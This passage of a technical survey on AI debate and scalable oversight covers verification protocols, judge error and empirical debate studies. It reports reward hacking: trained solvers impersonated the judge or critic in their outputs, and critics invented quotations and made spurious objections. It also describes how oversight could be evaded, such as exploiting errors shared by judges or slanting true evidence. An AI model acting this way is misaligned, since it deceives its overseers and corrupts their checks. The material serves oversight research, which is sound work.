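- The judge's leaf answers are correct. Otherwise, one mistaken answer in 191 runs could defeat an honest debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for dialogues with a single model, and requires each application to estimate how often people carry out a check wrongly.

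### How the guarantees differ from prover-estimator debate

The two protocols can handle the same arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. If each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes can be as high as ε times the sensitivity, as long as that product is below 1.

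If each of the 66 supporting studies has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority could be wrong up to 19% of the time, because the errors might occur together. If the errors were independent, this would happen less than once in 50 million cases. The 2025 method for building stable arguments relied on independence, a weakness that *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines. Fractional block sensitivity doesn't rely on it, because it already allows for the worst pattern of errors.

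Unlike the old protocol, the new one guarantees the same minimum chance of exposing a lie on every question, not just on average. An organiser who needs a verdict on a particular contract or paper can therefore use repeated runs as evidence about that case.

Prover-estimator debate also requires an estimator designed for a particular prover, whereas the new protocol's sampling method works against any first debater. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* therefore describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does.

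This description is too generous in two respects. A second debater who knows where the flaw is would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. And honesty benefits the first debater only if some argument for the truth passes the sensitivity check. If none does, an honest first debater loses immediately, while a dishonest one could invent answers that look stable, such as 66 supporting studies out of 99, and might survive 63 of every 64 runs. Rewarding the winner of a single run could then train the debater to lie. The organiser would need many runs per question, or a way for the debater to decline to answer without a penalty.

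### Checking one system without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them honest. In their setting, a single untrusted system runs a long computation that consults an oracle many times, and a much weaker verifier checks the result. They call the computation ε-robust if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

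In one version, the system records every question and answer and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the system can't change the list later. It then gives a short proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier asks to see some random entries and checks them with the oracle. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. With ε at 1%, 299 random checks would find a wrong entry at least 95% of the time, even in a list of millions.

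This version is secure only against a system that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against unlimited computing power but require more work from the verifier. Another of their protocols needs only one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle must follow a simple algebraic formula. A database can be converted into that form, but there is no known way to convert human judgment.

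Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. As in debate, the obstacle is fragile computations. If the result depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

Robustness gives every answer equal weight, even though some matter more. In the example with the government dataset, one wrong answer out of 100 can reverse the conclusion, so the computation tolerates no errors, and a uniform random check has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the dataset question. The weighted draws have about a 1 in 5 chance of exposing whatever lie the first debater tells. The single-system approach also requires specifying the whole computation in advance and carrying it out in full. Debaters only have to expand the branch that the second debater draws, so debate can handle arguments too long to write out.

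*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with a saved copy of the AI system. After the system has computed its list, the verifier asks for one entry, restores the system to its earlier state, and asks for another. The system can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions because it has no record of them. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

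They tested their protocol on computations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls, using an image classifier as the oracle. The verifier made around 76 queries and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. It ran faster than the direct computation only above about seven million calls. If the queries were independent spot checks, they could achieve that error rate only if about 30% of the answers behind a wrong result were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a computation needs very little checking if it tolerates many errors, but few important arguments are likely to tolerate so many.

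### Which arguments pass

An argument's sensitivity is high when there are many places where a single error would be enough to overturn its conclusion. The claim "none of the 5,000 clauses has a mistake" has a sensitivity of 5,000, while "this contract has a mistake in clause 7" has a sensitivity of 1. A conclusion that rests on one trial also has a sensitivity of only 1, because the second debater knows exactly where to look, even though such a conclusion may sound fragile.

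This makes it much easier to defend a specific accusation than a claim that the contract has no mistakes. But a debater who knows that the contract has a mistake, but not where, can't defend the accusation either, because it has to answer correctly for each clause. Neither side then has an argument that reliably wins. An argument that fails the sensitivity check may still have a true conclusion.

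Such rules are most promising for claims supported by many separate pieces of evidence, such as the claim that a drug works when two-thirds of studies find it effective. Even then, the margin matters, as with 66 supporting studies versus 50. In the discussion of the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals who is dishonest. Irving added that rewriting a problem algebraically can always create redundancy, but the first debater may then be unable to answer the resulting subclaims.

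Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against mistaken judges, but it doesn't make a lie in a long chain easier to find. Suppose five people check each step of a ten-step chain. Three wrong answers about the same step are enough to break the argument, so its sensitivity is 50/3, or about 17, compared with 10 without the repetition.

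Long mathematical proofs fail the sensitivity check for the same reason. If a proof has 400 steps and needs all of them, its sensitivity is 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step. The whole proof can then enter the debate as a single subclaim, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. The checking software may also have bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that, within a year, an incorrect machine-checked "proof" will survive scrutiny by both AI systems and people, though it says that not everyone agrees.

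Lean can't help with a long argument that depends on human judgment and fails if any step is wrong, such as an argument that all 5,000 clauses of a contract are sound. For those arguments, the organiser has to have every step checked, find a different argument, or do without a verdict.

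## Errors in the judge's own answers

Random sampling reliably exposes lies only if the judge answers every leaf question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and it matters whether these are judge noise, such as misreading a table when tired, or systematic error, such as a false belief that everyone in a field shares.

### How noise hides a liar

In the tree with three levels of splits, one run exposes a lie with a probability of 1/64, and 191 runs catch 95% of liars. If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest debater never loses, so a single loss proves that the debater lied.

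Now suppose the judge gets a random 2% of leaf questions wrong. (The following figures are a worked example, not a published result.) A liar can lose a run in two ways. The debate may reach a false answer that the judge recognises as false, or a true answer that the judge wrongly rejects. The total chance is

(1/64 × 0.98) + (63/64 × 0.02) ≈ 3.5%

An honest debater now loses 2% of runs, always because of the judge's mistakes. If the organiser still rejected every claim that lost even once in 191 runs, about 98% of honest debaters would fail. The organiser has to count losses instead, and work out whether the rate is closer to 2% or to 3.5%. Keeping the risk of error at 5% in each direction takes about

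(1.645 × (√(0.02 × 0.98) + √(0.035 × 0.965)) / 0.015)² ≈ 1,260 runs

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal curve. Over 1,260 runs, an honest debater loses about 25 times and a liar about 44, so the organiser would accept a claim if its debater lost at most 33 times.

This is more than six times the work, and it requires the organiser to know how often the judge makes mistakes. If the true error rate is 3.5% instead of 2%, an honest debater also loses about 44 times, and the organiser will almost certainly reject a true claim.

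Reducing the noise at each leaf takes fewer answers. If three people answer every leaf question independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.12%. The organiser then needs about 281 runs, or 843 answers in total, instead of 1,260.

Judges' answers to leaf questions may be much noisier than this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

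### When judges share a mistake

Running the debate more times doesn't help against systematic error. In the same tree, a liar who claims at every split that 66 of 99 subclaims are true has to answer at least 17 of them falsely. Over three levels, this comes to 17³ = 4,913 false answers among the 970,299 leaves, or about 0.5%. If judges happen to believe those false answers, they agree with the liar every time, and the liar never loses.

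A judge who is wrong about a random 2% of leaves is less dangerous than one who is wrong about 0.5% of them in places a liar can exploit. The liar can also choose which 17 subclaims to answer falsely. Rewarding a debater for winning during training encourages it to find subjects that judges reliably get wrong and lie about those.

The theorems for doubly-efficient debate don't rule out errors in the judge's own answers, because they treat human answers as correct by definition. If everyone shares a false belief, the theorems still hold, but the protocol reaches the conclusion that follows from that belief.

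*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage. It cites research in which even trained judges showed hindsight bias, errors in statistical reasoning, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they saw.

Model judges can also err more often in one direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) counted how often a judge endorsed a wrong answer and how often it rejected a right one. Wrong endorsements made up at least 70% of the mistakes in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats. In one set of 120 debates, all ten of the judge's mistakes were wrong endorsements. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern unless most of the proposed answers were wrong. One weaker pair of models made both kinds of mistake about equally often.

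### Allowing for some wrong answers in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in 2025, in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong about a limited share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In symbols, if x is a question drawn from some distribution μ and H is the human oracle, then

Pr(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε

The debate then has to produce the right verdict wherever those errors are, so Irving lets the opponent overrule some of the judge's answers. One debater argues that a claim is true. The opponent chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of the questions in μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any other.

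If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win exactly when some argument for the claim would survive any pattern of judge errors within the allowed limit. Irving was less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

In the example with 99 studies, an ε of 10%, measured over those 99 questions, lets the opponent overrule up to nine answers. If 66 studies support the claim, at least 57 still count as support afterwards, so the majority holds. If only 50 support it, the opponent can reverse the conclusion by overruling one answer.

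But the result depends heavily on the choice of μ. If the organiser instead measures ε over a million questions of the kind people normally answer, the opponent may overrule 100,000 answers, including all 99 about these studies. No argument based on those 99 answers can then succeed.

Irving also pointed out a danger in the other direction, that trained debaters may steer debates towards strange questions that people rarely face. People could be right about nearly all ordinary questions and still be wrong about most of the ones these debaters ask. The organiser could measure ε over the questions that come up in debates, which are at least known, but it is much harder to justify assuming that people are usually right about questions chosen by debaters who are trying to win.

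The opponent's rule is also too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggested using a saved copy of the opponent instead, as in cross-examination. The organiser asks the copy whether to reject the human answer to a given question, and resets it after each reply. The organiser can check that the copy doesn't reject too many answers by testing it on random questions from μ. But the opponent must work out in advance which answers it will want to reject. Irving thought it might be possible to build up the copy's decisions during the debate, but didn't know how.

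Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Dai also gave an example that made him pessimistic. In it, the judge is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The oracle's answers cover all possible programs, and only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to this one. The opponent can overrule every relevant answer and stay within the limit, so the first debater has little chance unless it can prove the result without the oracle.

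In his reply, Irving offered two ways to set ε. One is to pay teams with more expertise and time for better answers to some questions, and see how often the ordinary answers differ. This requires knowing μ, which Irving called hard, and it misses any mistake that the better team also makes. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended task, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the debates can tolerate, but the judges may make more errors than that.

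Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce mistakes that all point in the same direction. A value of ε measured with rested judges and neutral questions may therefore not apply to an actual debate.

### Checks that a person may carry out wrongly

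Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) instead counts human mistakes in every round. In its setup, one language model defends a claim and one person checks it, with no opposing debater. In their example, the model defends the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap", and checks it against the records.

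The guarantee uses two numbers for each round:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. With J requirements and one conflict, q = 1 − 1/J.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A false claim fails if the check would expose it and the person does the check properly. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

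1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1 divided by this number. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim. The person rejects the claim if it fails a single check or if the rounds run out. Under these rules, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, no matter how the model answers and even if the person decides along the way when to stop.

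Suppose someone checks the 66 supporting studies in this way. If the claim is false, a random check has at least a 17/66 chance of exposing it. With δ at 5%, someone who never makes mistakes needs 11 passes in a row. Someone who carries out 90% of checks correctly needs 12, so the same protection against false claims takes only one more check.

The judge's errors affect true claims much more, because wrongly failing a single check is enough to reject one. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is c raised to the power of the number of rounds. For the person who is right 90% of the time, that is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The chance rises to about 80% for a person who is right 98% of the time, and reaching 95% requires getting more than 99.5% of checks right.

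Smaller checks may be easier to do correctly, but they add rounds in which something can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues work out when the gain in accuracy outweighs the risk from the extra rounds. In an example about multiplying matrices, five small random checks meet both error targets, but one large calculation with the same total effort doesn't. They assumed the figures for mental effort.

The value of c has to hold whatever answer the model gives. If a reviewer checks answers correctly 98% of the time when they are clear but only 60% of the time when the model cites records in a confusing order, the guarantee requires c = 0.6. If everyone would misjudge a certain check in the same way, c for that check is zero, the formula gives 1, and passing the check adds no evidence. The formula handles systematic error correctly only if the organiser already knows which checks it affects.

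This paper can't be used to estimate c, because its simulations used a second language model as the checker and involved no people. An organiser would have to measure c using answers written to mislead.

### What debate does to prior beliefs

A judge's existing beliefs are a source of systematic error. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

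Each judge chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and far more choices changed from false to true than the other way.

Raising judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it makes a large difference if an organiser uses many judges. If each of 101 judges independently had a 41.3% chance of being right about a question, their majority vote would be right about 4% of the time. If each judge's chance were 57.6%, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But the study's figures are averages over many questions, so most judges may still have been wrong about some questions after the debate.

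The evidence that debate changed the underlying belief is weaker. In a separate experiment, judges read a debate about one part of a subject and then answered a question about another part. 58.4% answered correctly, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave language models true or false beliefs through written instructions. Debate often entrenched the false ones. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, the share of correct answers fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, and with GPT-5.2 it fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Some may just have been following the first instruction, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes that models make without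 such instructions.

Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove a mistake they all share. In experiments where every judge was a copy of the same model, increasing the panel from three to seven raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 53.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Letting the judges discuss the case created another problem. In the seven-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

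The judges on the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personalities helped. It does suggest that an organiser should look for judges who make different mistakes before adding more of the same kind. Groups of people who voted after the debate went from 43.1% to 62.5% correct. Discussion added nothing to what people had already gained from reading the debates.

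### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Trusting only confident judges helped somewhat to filter out mistakes in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Across the human judgments they pooled, 61.3% were correct after the debate. Among judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold.

Recchia and colleagues found that checking an answer could make people more confident in it even when it was wrong. They studied advice from a single model rather than a debate. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the participants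 also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them test its answer.

The model was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but on average, research still increased their confidence in its wrong answers.

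Many participants took finding nothing against an answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote, after researching a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This reasoning leaves a judge vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. The list of research questions didn't help much because, in the experts' judgment, only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In a debate, an opposing debater looks for the flaw, so the effect may be smaller, but this experiment didn't test that.

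Making the evidence easier to read can also raise judges' confidence without improving their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza through the agent and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although there were only two.

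The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants noticed wrong results only 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong results often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The comparison is rough because the tasks weren't evenly divided between the designs.

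For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 77.1% of results correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they spotted a wrong result, they took about 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 compared with 3.6. The confidence interval for this increase ranges from almost no effect to a very large one.

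These were records of an agent's actions, not arguments from two opponents, but the result is still a warning for anyone trying to make refutations easier to follow. A new layout may make judges faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors, so an organiser should measure how many planted errors judges catch with it.

### A correct verdict with slanted evidence

A judge can also answer the question under debate correctly but form a false impression of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins with true evidence. But this debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks the true evidence that points to poor maintenance.

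Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this in doubly-efficient debate. The debater shifts all the probabilities it states slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact that is not part of the question.

With K = 1, as in the earlier example, a shift of less than about 0.04 percentage points (a quarter of the error that the judge tolerates) has almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. But over many steps, the shifts add up to a pattern. The information that the transcript gives about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

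(size of the shift)² × number of steps

until it reaches a limit set by how uncertain the hidden fact was to begin with. For a shift of 0.04 percentage points, this product reaches 1 after roughly six million steps.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a lean across several steps as well as to a single step. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but a consistent lean doesn't, so the judge can apply a stricter limit to the average than to any one step. Their theorem covers a lean of 0.04 percentage points once the average includes 256 steps. Catching a lean half as large takes four times as many steps, so the judge has more to check.

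This analysis involves no human judges. It measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not whether anyone notices this information or draws a false conclusion from it. The information may even be true and useful. The bridge example therefore illustrates a possible harm that the theorems don't measure.

It is also a different failure from a false claim that survives. The claim that the bridge is unsafe is true, so soundness and completeness both hold. The honest side has no false statement to refute, however much effort it makes, and running the debate again gives the same correct verdict. The failure doesn't affect someone who uses only the verdict, for instance to close the bridge, but someone who reads the transcript may wrongly blame the maintenance crew. An organiser who needs to know what caused the damage should hold a separate debate about the cause, where the opponent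 has a reason to bring up the evidence that the first debate left out.

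## What debates with human and model judges have shown

Most debate experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. This can show that debate works better than another method, but not why some verdicts were still wrong. The honest debater may have failed to find the flaw in its opponent's argument, or may have found it and failed to convince the judge. Only a few experiments recorded enough to tell which happened.

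Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. Julian Michael, who worked on several of the earlier experiments, describes consultancy in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the strictest version, the organiser makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer. Other experiments compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. The choice of comparison can change an experiment's conclusion, because a judge who hears a persuasive consultant can do worse than one who gets no help.

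### Weak judges and answers they can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested debates in which the judge could see the full problem and proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the answer and said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family decided whether the answer was correct.

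The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In June, Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 hard maths problems. The debater was sometimes much better at the problems than the judge. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

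The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect answers. It penalises judges who approve everything. For example, Opus 4.6 got about 61% of the puzzles right, so a judge who approved all its answers would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
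|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
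| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy. In maths, however, part of that gain came from consultancy lowering the judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Compared with the answer alone, debate helped noticeably in only four pairings: Gemini, Opus, and the larger Qwen models on both code and maths.

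Where debate helped in the May study, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic gave judges something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In these pairings, a single critique and a full debate led to the same verdict at least 94% of the time.

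This design can separate two kinds of failure because it records the critic's opinion as well as the judge's verdict. A critic that endorses a wrong answer hasn't found the flaw, while one that objects but fails to persuade the judge at least suspected a flaw.

In the three pairings where debate helped in May, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, and most of the critic's mistakes came from endorsing wrong answers, so the main remaining obstacle was finding the flaw. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also did less of its own checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it.

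The critic may have failed to find the flaw even though finding it was computationally feasible. The experiment didn't vary how much computation the critic could use, so it can't show whether a longer search would have caught more errors. A critic that endorses a wrong answer also doesn't know that anything is wrong, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument often knows there is a flaw.

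The June update suggests that judges also accepted critics' mistakes. On code, the larger Qwen judge had a recall (a measure of how often it labelled answers correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion despite instructions to check both sides.

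They also write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different structure of debate and particular differences in computing power. This reads the concern too narrowly, since a critic can fail to locate a flaw under any set of rules. A better reason is that wrong answers to these problems often have short refutations. A wrong program fails on some input, and once the critic has that input, the judge can check it by tracing a few lines of code. The debates also never narrowed a large claim down through many subclaims, which is the process that makes the flaw in an obfuscated argument hard to find.

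In the discussion of the June update, Michael objected that the format "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and is more like a grader with extra support. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models both in this format and in a zero-sum one. The objection matters for obfuscation because no debater had to defend an answer known to be false. The proposer gave its best answer and then argued for it, so the study mainly measures how well a critic catches honest mistakes.

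### Debaters that learn from the judge's verdicts

Training is a harder test of debate, because a debater rewarded for winning may discover tricks that nobody intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used the problem, solution and critique to judge whether the final answer was right. It never saw the correct answer, and it stayed fixed during training. They compared this with the same training without a critic.

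Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

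The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy held up as training continued, because an organiser who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on a fixed set of solutions and used the correct answers to reward them. The critics learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was their only task, but they improved only slowly when they had to convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback.

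Difficulty finding the flaw could produce the same result. A critic can discover that a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself and getting a different answer, without knowing which line contains the mistake. The experiment therefore separates knowing that an answer is wrong from persuading the judge, but it doesn't show whether persuasion failed because the critic couldn't locate the flaw or because the judge wasn't convinced when shown it. The judge also had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so even after the critic pointed out a faulty step, the judge might have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was still right.

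Length limits also complicate the results. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This controlled the judge's bias but left no room for refutations that take longer to explain. If a false claim survives under such a limit, refuting it may take too much work, or the refutation may just be too long for the limit.

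When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. According to Kenton and colleagues, critics in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In these cases the judge accepts a false refutation that takes almost no effort to produce, which is a different failure from a true refutation taking too much effort for anyone to produce.

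Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. It did so at first, but during training it soon learned to ignore the instruction, because it won more often by solving the problems correctly. This is encouraging for debate, but it also means that by the end of training no model was deliberately defending a false claim, so the solver was under no pressure to become good at hiding flaws.

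To study this pressure with fewer resources, the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled many debate statements instead of training the models in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, the group sampled 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique. It then measured what happened as the debaters increasingly chose the statements that did best with a weak judge. The 28 main questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, and their answers could be checked automatically.

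On the programming tasks, choosing the answers the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, although a small benefit would have been hard to detect with so few questions. On the Lean proofs, giving the proposer more time to think helped more than debate did.

Arcadia Alignment reports a limitation that shows how difficulty in finding flaws can look like judge error. To save money, the group turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so the critic had to search for flaws in front of the judge. It often raised several false objections before it reached a real flaw. By then, the judge was suspicious and might ignore a correct objection. The trouble started because the critic couldn't search before it spoke, but anyone who looked only at the final exchange would blame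 the judge.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Earlier experiments created a gap between debaters and judge by hiding a text from the judge. They used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about stories, which Guan and Hou later used for prover-estimator debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues held debates of one or two turns on these questions and let the judges look at the text for 90 seconds. The debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

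*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) hid the story from the judge completely. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted real quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

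With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.04). Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and when they did, they fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 used less than half as many quotations as they did and often repeated them. It was also bad at lying, as judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

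Stronger language models did better a year later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again hid the story from the judges, who were either people or weaker models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

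Those debaters became more persuasive by choosing the best of several drafts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves. They describe their work as the first to show that such training makes judges more accurate. Earlier training by Radhakrishnan had produced no significant gain.

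Debate may have produced these results by helping the judge reason about evidence, or just by delivering evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from delivering evidence.

Hiding the text keeps judges from answering from prior knowledge and, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, leaves their reasoning abilities intact. But leaving those abilities intact also makes the method a weaker model of advanced AI. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence in it, while an advanced system may reach a conclusion through reasoning that people find hard to follow even when they can see all the evidence.

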